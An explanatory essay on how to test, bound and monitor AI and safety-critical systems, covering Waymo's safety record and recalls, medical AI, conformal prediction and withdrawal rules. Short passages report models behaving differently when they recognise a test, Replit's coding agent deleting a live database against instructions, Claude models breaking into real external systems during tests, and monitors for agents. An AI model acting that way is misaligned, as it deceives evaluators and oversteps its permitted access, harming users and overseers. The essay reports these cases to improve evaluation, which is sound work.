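chance of lasting another s hours = t / (t + s)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there are even odds that it will run for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance that it will run for another million. An engineer who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must already believe, before the test, that the system can run that long. Littlewood and Strigini also note that a repair can undo earlier evidence, since a bad repair may add a worse fault than the one it removed. Only another long run without failures can restore confidence.

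Requirements this strict follow from the number of aircraft. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

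Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that software with only one input a day meets their requirement, if a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second. An X-ray tool can likewise process a million old images quickly. But somebody has to know the right answer for each image, so testers usually run out of labelled cases long before computing time.

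### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3/1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

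By the end of September 2025, the taxi company Waymo had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, 31 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace it would reach 275 million around the end of 2026, and its service has expanded since.

The distance alone doesn't satisfy Kalra and Paddock's condition, which also requires that nobody dies. By September 2025, Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes. In both, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, but a fair comparison has to count them because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of who caused them. With two events, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, or 5.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is more than four times the human figure, though the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. At that point,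 it wasn't possible to tell from the record whether Waymo's cars were more or less deadly than human drivers.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. Human drivers in the same cities have roughly four injury crashes per million miles, or about 500 over 127 million miles. Waymo reports about 80% fewer injury crashes and about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These differences are too large to be luck, but they depend on the company's estimate of how people would have driven on the same roads, including how many minor crashes people never report to the police.

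This record is evidence about one company's cars in the places where they drove, mostly city streets in warm parts of the United States. It is little help in judging how they would perform in snow, or on motorways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025. Waymo also changed its software along the way, sometimes through recalls, so many versions of it drove these miles.

### Testing a model and testing how it was made

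Adding those miles together makes sense only if each version was about as safe as the others, or if the company's way of producing new versions is itself reliable. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show how hard it is to test a training procedure. They distinguish between two quantities:

error of a finished model = its average error on new cases

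error of a training procedure = the average of that error over all the training sets and random seeds it might have used

A held-out test can easily measure the error of a finished model. But Luo and Barber prove that no test can establish much about the procedure that trained the model unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. The proof covers every method that treats the procedure as a black box, even one that retrains the model any number of times on reshuffled or simulated data.

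Suppose a developer has 500,000 labelled X-rays for training, plus a few thousand for testing. Training each model on 100,000 produces five models with no training images in common. If all five work well, the developer has five clean cases, not 500,000. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper bound of 45%, so almost half of all training runs could still produce a bad model.

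Luo and Barber show that assuming the procedure is stable, so that small changes to the data hardly affect the model, helps only if the procedure returns practically the same model every time. Their result doesn't rule out better estimates by people who understand how a procedure works. For instance, it is fairly easy to estimate the error of a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar training cases. Nobody understands the training of large neural networks that well, and the experiments on underspecification found real differences between finished models.

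A vendor that retrains a model every month and tests each version on 300 fresh cases never gets the bound for the current version below 1%, even after a year with 3,600 clean cases.

A buyer can carry over some of the earlier evidence by running the old and new versions on the same unlabelled cases, because:

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + share of cases where they differ

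Suppose the old version passed all 1,000 labelled cases, which bounds its failure rate at 0.3%, and the two versions agree on all 3,000 fresh cases, which bounds their disagreement rate at 0.1%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the buyer can be at least 90% confident that the new version's failure rate is at most 0.4%, the sum of the two. This works for yes-or-no decisions but not for letters, because two letters can be worded differently and both be right.

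### When clean cases count for less

The n in the rule of three should include only cases that could have exposed a failure. If a language model saw 600 of 1,000 test questions during training, only the other 400 count, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.75%, not 0.3%. In 2023 the engineer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems published before 2021, but none of ten recent ones. Testers who write new questions should keep them private, replace them after use, and check the vendor's terms, because a vendor that trains on its customers' requests may train on the test questions too.

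A clean result also depends on the checkers noticing failures. If the doctors who check the letters catch only half of the bad ones, 300 letters without a reported problem provide about as much evidence as 150 letters checked perfectly, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 2%. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 public incidents and judged that existing monitoring had missed 53% of them. One independent researcher chose and classified the incidents, so the percentage may not hold more widely. Testers can measure their own doctors' detection rate by planting known errors among the letters and counting how many the doctors find.

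The test sample must also resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose only 30 of 3,000 clean cases are patients over 80, but this group will make up 20% of the hospital's patients. The test rules out only failure rates above 9.5% for this group, so failures in the group alone could bring the overall rate to 1.9%, compared with the 0.1% limit that 3,000 representative cases would give. Reweighting the results can't make up for the missing cases.

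A clean result rules out less risk when the developer has tested repeatedly. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such systems on separate samples and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Bringing that chance back down to about 5% takes 600 cases per system, the same number as for 20 groups. Adding cases to correct for the number of attempts doesn't work if the developer fixes each failure and reuses the same cases, because the system can reach a perfect score on those 300 cases while still failing as often on others. The buyer needs a final test on cases that the developer has never seen.

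Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests.

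If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the cases it doesn't recognise show how it will behave in ordinary use, and adding thousands of cases it does recognise doesn't help. Testers should use real past requests with the software and tools used in daily work, or run a silent trial, in which the model handles live requests but nobody acts on its output. They can also remove obvious signs of a test from half of the cases and see whether the failure rate changes. An unchanged rate is only mildly reassuring, because the model may be responding to signs the testers haven't noticed.

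### What other evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian statistics also uses what people knew beforehand. It starts with a prior, a curve that shows how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues suppose that experts expect the new agent to have the same average risk as the old one, 0.15%, and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the experts can be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gave 1.8%.

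Most of that improvement comes from the prior. The curve that Winkler and colleagues fit to the two judgements also implies about a two-thirds chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, a much stronger belief than either judgement suggests. The bound also depends on the choice among supposedly neutral priors. One common choice gives 1.8%, another about 1.1%, and a third practically zero.

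Winkler and colleagues still prefer a full statement of beliefs to a cautious bound, and they give a good example. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a false positive rate of up to 0.023%. Since the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, that bound implies about a 2% chance that she was ill. The researchers' best estimate, one false positive in 14,000, implies a 5% chance. Assuming a high false positive rate is cautious when deciding whether to trust a test, but here it made a serious illness look less likely.

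A company's record with earlier products is weaker evidence than it sounds. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if all you know is that all n earlier projects met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Strong claims also need very high confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines this relationship. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but can't say anything about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the system fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next use could be just over 1%.

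Simulation can supply billions of miles or millions of patients, but only within what its builders thought to include:

total failure rate = rate of failures the simulator can reproduce + rate of failures it can't

Simulated miles without a failure can lower the estimated rate of failures that the simulator reproduces, but only real miles can bound the rate of other failures. In 2021 Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all 52 collisions in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash. Even if the simulator is accurate, 52 cases without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. And because people had caused all of these crashes, the test couldn't reveal a mistake that only software would make.

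Testers can also focus on cases where failures seem likely. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend designing tests around rare but severe situations, as software engineers do. Suppose 2% of X-ray reports are unusually long and confusing, and the tester is sure that the language model fails only on those. Three hundred clean letters from such reports bound the failure rate there at 1%, and so at 0.02% overall. A random sample would need 15,000 clean letters for the same overall bound. But the smaller test relies on the tester being right that the other 98% are safe. If the only evidence for this is 300 clean letters from ordinary reports, the overall bound rises to about 1%.

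## Keeping the system within its tested limits

The written scope for the X-ray tool excludes images from portable machines, but a busy radiographer could still send it one, and the tool would score that image like any other. To enforce the limit, the hospital needs a way to block these images before they reach the tool or withhold their scores from the radiologist.

### Rules that run outside the model

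The most dependable limits are simple rules in ordinary software that runs before the model. An X-ray file normally carries a header with details such as the patient's age, the machine and the view. A short program can read the header, send the model only front-view images of adult outpatients from the two approved machines, and label everything else "not assessed". An engineer can read the whole program and test every branch.

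The rules depend on an accurate header. In 2002 Mark Güld and colleagues checked headers at a German university hospital and found the wrong body part in 15.3% of them. The program should reject an image if a field is empty or two fields conflict, because the patient then just waits in the ordinary queue.

A rule can also restrict where a system works. A robotaxi company can mark the permitted roads on a map and program the route planner to ignore the rest. Waymo tightened limits of this kind in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes an empty car that reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The software could slow a car and then drive it into the water anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and according to NHTSA, its interim remedy was to restrict driving further in bad weather and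 update its maps. Such restrictions can reduce the risk without requiring the software to recognise deep water.

Rules like these cover only conditions that someone has named in advance and that ordinary software can check. For example, a program can read an image's header and exclude images from portable machines, but no header field records whether a patient's lungs look unlike any in the training set.

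### Letting the system decline

Some cases pass every rule and still give the system trouble. It can then abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and passes the case to a person or a simpler procedure. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s when this pays:

refer the case if chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a referral

If a wrong answer costs €2,000 on average and a specialist's check costs €20, the system should refer any case it has more than a 1% chance of getting wrong. If the specialist gets 0.5% of those cases wrong, the cut-off rises to 1.5%.

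Chow's rule needs an accurate estimate of the chance of error, but neural networks are often overconfident. A tester can check for this by collecting all the cases in which the network gave 99% confidence and counting how many it got right.

Erik Jones and colleagues reported in 2020 that letting image and text classifiers abstain on their least confident cases raised overall accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for some. If a system relies on a shortcut that fails for one group, it may be confident in its mistakes about that group. Abstaining on low-confidence cases then removes correct answers and keeps the errors.

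A model can also raise its accuracy score by guessing. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A buyer who compared accuracy alone would have picked o4-mini, which made almost three times as many errors. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on questions that had no good answer, often because a necessary fact was missing, and found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining. Newer models have replaced all of these, so a buyer should ask for current figures on right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

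### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses a model's raw confidence to produce a list of possible answers instead of one. These lists are guaranteed to contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. The method works with any model, including a black-box one.

Suppose a network gives each chest X-ray a probability for "lung cancer", "other finding" and "clear", and the hospital will accept a list without the right label in 5% of cases. The procedure is:

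1. Collect 999 labelled images from the hospital that played no part in training.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right label, so that a high score means the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Say it is 0.82.
4. For a new image, list every label with a score of 0.82 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.18.

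If the network gives a new image 0.93 for "clear", 0.05 for "other finding" and 0.02 for "lung cancer", the list contains only "clear". If it gives 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21, all three labels go on the list and the case goes to a radiologist.

To prove this, we add the new image's score for its right label to the 999 others, which gives 1,000 scores. If the new image comes from the same mix of cases as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). The right label is on the list exactly when that rank is 950 or lower, so the chance that it is on the list is 950/1,000, or 95%. The proof holds even for a poor network, though a poor network produces longer lists.

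The 95% is an average, taken partly over the different sets of 999 images the hospital could have collected. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so it will usually lie between 93.6% and 96.3%.

It is also an average over patients, which matters more. The rate could be 97% for nine-tenths of patients and 77% for the rest:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

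Out of 10,000 patients, the list would then omit the right label for 270 of the 9,000 in the larger group and 230 of the 1,000 in the smaller one. If the hospital knows which patients are in the smaller group, it can calibrate for them separately. With 99 images from that group, the hospital would take the 95th score, and the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points.

Groups that nobody has named are much harder to protect. The hospital could lower its target error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Then, even if all the errors fell on one group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, that group's error rate could not exceed 5%. But the hospital would have to use the 995th score instead of the 950th, and many more lists would be too long to be useful. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can do much better than this without further assumptions.

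The guarantee also does not limit errors to 5% of the cases the system decides alone. Suppose 60% of lists have one label and the longer lists always include the right one. The 5% of lists that are wrong then all have one label, so the error rate among one-label lists is 5/60, or 8.3%. A hospital that wants to act on one-label lists should measure their error rate directly.

The proof also fails if the new cases come from a different mix, because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version that lengthens the lists a little after each miss and shortens them a little after each success. This keeps the long-run error rate on target even as conditions change, if the outcomes arrive soon enough to adjust to. A parcel company predicting delivery times learns the outcome within days, but a hospital may wait a year to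 learn whether a patient had cancer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers also build detectors for inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors flag inputs on which the network has low confidence. Others measure how far the network's internal summary of an image is from those of the training images, which is the same idea as the chemists' leverage.

These detectors do well when an input is obviously different from the training data. In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared dozens of methods on a benchmark called OpenOOD. For a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs, the best methods reached an AUC of about 0.96 on clearly different pictures, such as close-ups of textures. The best AUC was only about 0.78 on objects that resembled the training categories but didn't belong to any of them. A method published later that year raised that score to about 0.81.

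Some of the published scores are also unreliable. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half the images in some popular test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images contained an object from one of the familiar categories. This lowered the scores of detectors that correctly accepted those images.

Suppose a hospital's detector stops 80% of unfamiliar images but also wrongly stops 10% of familiar ones. If 100 of the year's 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it stops 80 of those and 990 familiar ones, so more than nine in ten of the images it stops are familiar. The hospital may accept that if stopped images only join the normal queue, but it probably won't if a specialist has to investigate every one.

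The detector may also measure the wrong thing. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of these methods don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A confidence-based detector will reject a familiar image that is hard to classify and accept an unfamiliar one that the network classifies with high confidence. Joris Guérin and colleagues had already pointed out that users care whether the answer is wrong, and that a system can be right about an unfamiliar input or make a mistake on a familiar one.

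Theory sets a limit that no better design can overcome. Let D be the distance between the familiar and unfamiliar mixes of inputs, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. For any detector:

share of unfamiliar inputs caught ≤ share of familiar inputs stopped + D

If D is 0.2 and the hospital accepts stopping 5% of familiar images, no detector can catch more than 25% of the unfamiliar ones. If the inputs look the same as before and only the right answers have changed, as when the arrival of Covid-19 changed the likely diagnosis for patients who had lost their sense of smell, D is 0 and the detector does no better than stopping cases at random.

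Even when D is large, a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't be sure of catching them. Any detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will miss every unfamiliar one if they all fall within the region it accepts. Lily Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Detection can fail even with ordinary data. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was, and it rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those it was trained on.

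A buyer can therefore ask only how well a detector catches specific problems that are likely to occur. For the X-ray tool, a tester could submit 200 images from portable machines, 200 images of children and 200 side views, and count how many the detector stops.

### What happens when the system stops

When a system declines a case, a fallback procedure takes over, and that procedure needs testing too. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by the company Cruise, which also struck her. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started the standard safe response of pulling over to the kerb. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a crash.

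Refusals also tend to come all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at the same time that the answers came late and cars blocked junctions. The same could happen at the hospital. If its tool normally refers 10% of 80 images a day, a radiologist has eight extra cases to review, but a software update that changes every image from an X-ray machine could raise that to as many as 80.

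People also need to stay able to do the work without the system. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The study had no randomized comparison group, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop. A hospital can guard against loss of skill by having radiologists work without the tool one day a month, which also shows whether the fallback can handle a full day's cases.

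### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's experience on American freeways in 2026 shows that a map can enforce some limits, but the model has to enforce others itself. A map can keep a car off freeways altogether, but to stay out of a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago, the car has to recognise the cones and give them enough weight when choosing its path.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, describes how one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars were warned of closures and how they responded. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.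 Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had a fix, but began resuming freeway service before every car had received it. According to NHTSA's amended filing of 2 July, Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and finished updating its driverless cars on 29 June. It may have sent only updated cars back at first, but the filing doesn't make this clear.

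*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the next filing that, despite the fix, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

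California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It also objected to a car that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Those markets were Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

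On 19 November Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. It was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so this time Waymo took the cars off freeways. But they had carried passengers there throughout the period of the eight incidents in October and early November.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the November recall's closed-lane incidents, and 11 incidents in about six weeks is not many for a fleet of that size. But the incidents came in clusters of five, seven and three cars, because the cars run similar software and tend to make the same mistake at the same place. A crew that has seen one car drive through its cones can't assume the next will do better. A rule that closed a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car entered a closed lane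 might have kept many of the others out.

The three days after the November update were also far too few to show that it worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, a fleet with unchanged software would go three days without an incident about half the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 14 days of similar driving without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 140 to show that it had fallen by 90%. Because the incidents cluster, the real figures would be higher. Waymo could collect this evidence with specialists at the wheel before it carries passengers on freeways again.

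### Limits on general-purpose agents

General-purpose agents (language models that can run commands, open web pages and send messages) are harder to confine than a driverless car, which has only one task. People buy these agents for tasks that nobody has listed. An agent can also reach the same result by many routes, so a rule that blocks one of them may achieve little.

Telling an agent what not to do is the weakest way to limit it. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin instructed Replit's coding agent to change nothing without permission, and it deleted his live database anyway. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. An agent without the password to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads or ignores its instructions.

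Someone also has to check that the barriers exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which a misconfiguration had connected the test systems to the internet, and Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Before starting an agent, a tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test system and confirm that the attempt fails.

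Companies can also have a second program watch the agent and stop it when an action looks forbidden, but false alarms add up over a long task. If the monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 200, and a task takes 200 actions, it will interrupt 63% of tasks (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). It is usually better to let the agent work freely on things that staff can undo, and to require a person's approval for the few that they can't, such as payments and deletions. The hospital's letter-writing model hardly needs a monitor, because it can receive the text of one report and return one letter without access to patient records or email.

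### Monitoring and withdrawal

Even a system used within its tested limits can get worse as conditions change. The earliest sign is often a change in its output, which staff can measure without knowing the correct answers.

In its acceptance test, the X-ray tool flagged 15% of images. If the hospital takes 400 eligible images a week, it should expect about 60 flags, and the standard error of the weekly share is

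√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 1.8 percentage points

A common convention is to investigate when a result is more than three standard errors from the expected value. Here, staff would investigate any week with 38 or fewer flags (below 9.6%) or 82 or more (above 20.4%). If nothing has changed, chance alone will set off this alarm about once in seven years.

If the true share rises to 20%, the check has about a 43% chance of catching the change each week. If it rises only to 17%, the weekly chance is about 4%, and the change could go unnoticed for half a year. Running the same check on each quarter's 5,200 images narrows the limits to 13.5% and 16.5%, which would catch the smaller change about five times in six. The hospital should also check each machine separately, because a rise on one can cancel a fall on the other.

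Even if the share of images flagged stays steady, the hospital needs outcomes to know whether the flags are right. With one cancer per 100 images, it sees about four cancers a week. The hospital might decide to withdraw the tool if it misses 20 or more of any batch of 100 confirmed cancers. A tool that misses 10% of cancers would break this rule by chance in only about one batch in 500, while one that misses 25% would break it in about nine batches out of ten. But each batch takes 25 weeks to fill, and some cancers come to light only a year after the X-ray, so the tool could miss a quarter of all cancers for well over a year before anyone withdrew it.

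The hospital therefore needs a faster measure too, even if it is less certain. A radiologist reads every image within seven days, so staff can count the suspected cancers the tool didn't flag each week. For some systems, outcomes are misleading as well as slow to appear. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a useful alert may look like a false one in the records.

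Every update should be tested, including on tasks the system already handled correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. It traces the fault to software from the release of 20 August 2025 onwards. Waymo sent out a fix late that year, but as Claims Journal reports, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. A vendor should keep every past failure as a permanent test case, add variations so the software can't pass by learning a single example, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one performs worse.

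The hospital should write the withdrawal rule before launch, because afterwards there will be people who depend on the system, like the police forces whose complaints restored a biased threshold. The rule for the X-ray tool could be:

- The head of radiology, or the senior radiologist on duty, can switch the tool off at once without asking the vendor.
- They must do so if the tool misses 20 of 100 confirmed cancers, if a weekly alarm has no explanation after five working days, or if images from an excluded machine reach it.
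- All images then join the ordinary seven-day queue.
- The tool returns only after it passes the original acceptance test on new cases, and someone outside the project signs the result.

California's order is similar. It has no expiry date and remains in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

American recall records provide the best evidence on how often approved medical AI needs correcting. Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so hospitals should watch a new device most closely in the first months.

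Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. This alone is weak evidence that trials prevent recalls, because the FDA authorises most AI devices based on their similarity to earlier ones, without requiring a trial, and most of the devices that were never recalled had not been through one either. Listed companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that pressure from investors leads to hasty launches. Another possible reason is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

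A recall often consists of a software update or a warning letter, so 182 recalls don't mean that hospitals stopped using a device 182 times. The lack of recalls for 94% of the devices doesn't show that they work well, either. Boris Babic and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the FDA's database of adverse events is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Its forms are better suited to reporting a broken pump or a burnt patient than a gradual loss of accuracy at one hospital, which the staff may never notice.

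### What limits cost

A limit that prevents errors also prevents the system from helping. If Waymo's cars were as safe on freeways as they appear to be on city streets, every passenger who took an ordinary taxi because of the ban would face a higher risk of injury. Nobody can yet say whether they are that safe, because public freeway service has run for only a year. It is reasonable to give up the benefit when the evidence is this thin and the people at risk are road workers who never agreed to the trial.

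Strict limits can also overload the people who receive the refused cases. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues described clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to look for diabetic eye damage in photographs. The system had been very accurate in the laboratory, and its developers had set it to reject poor images. Many clinics took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Clinics then had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy, and the trip could mean a day off work. The developers could have discovered this by running the system silently at one clinic for a week.

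The opposite danger is a reviewer who agrees with everything the system suggests. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers, so the figures may overstate the effect in practice. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that human review will catch most of a system's errors.

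Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool, such as a hammer. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As a system improves and its errors become rarer, the reviewer's job therefore becomes harder.

Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and telling screeners immediately afterwards whether they caught them. A hospital can likewise keep planting errors in its letters after the test is over, using software to remove them before the letters go out. If a doctor signs 100 letters a week and five contain planted errors, the hospital will have about 65 results after three months. If the doctor has caught 39 of them, the hospital should assume that roughly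 40% of the real errors are reaching patients.
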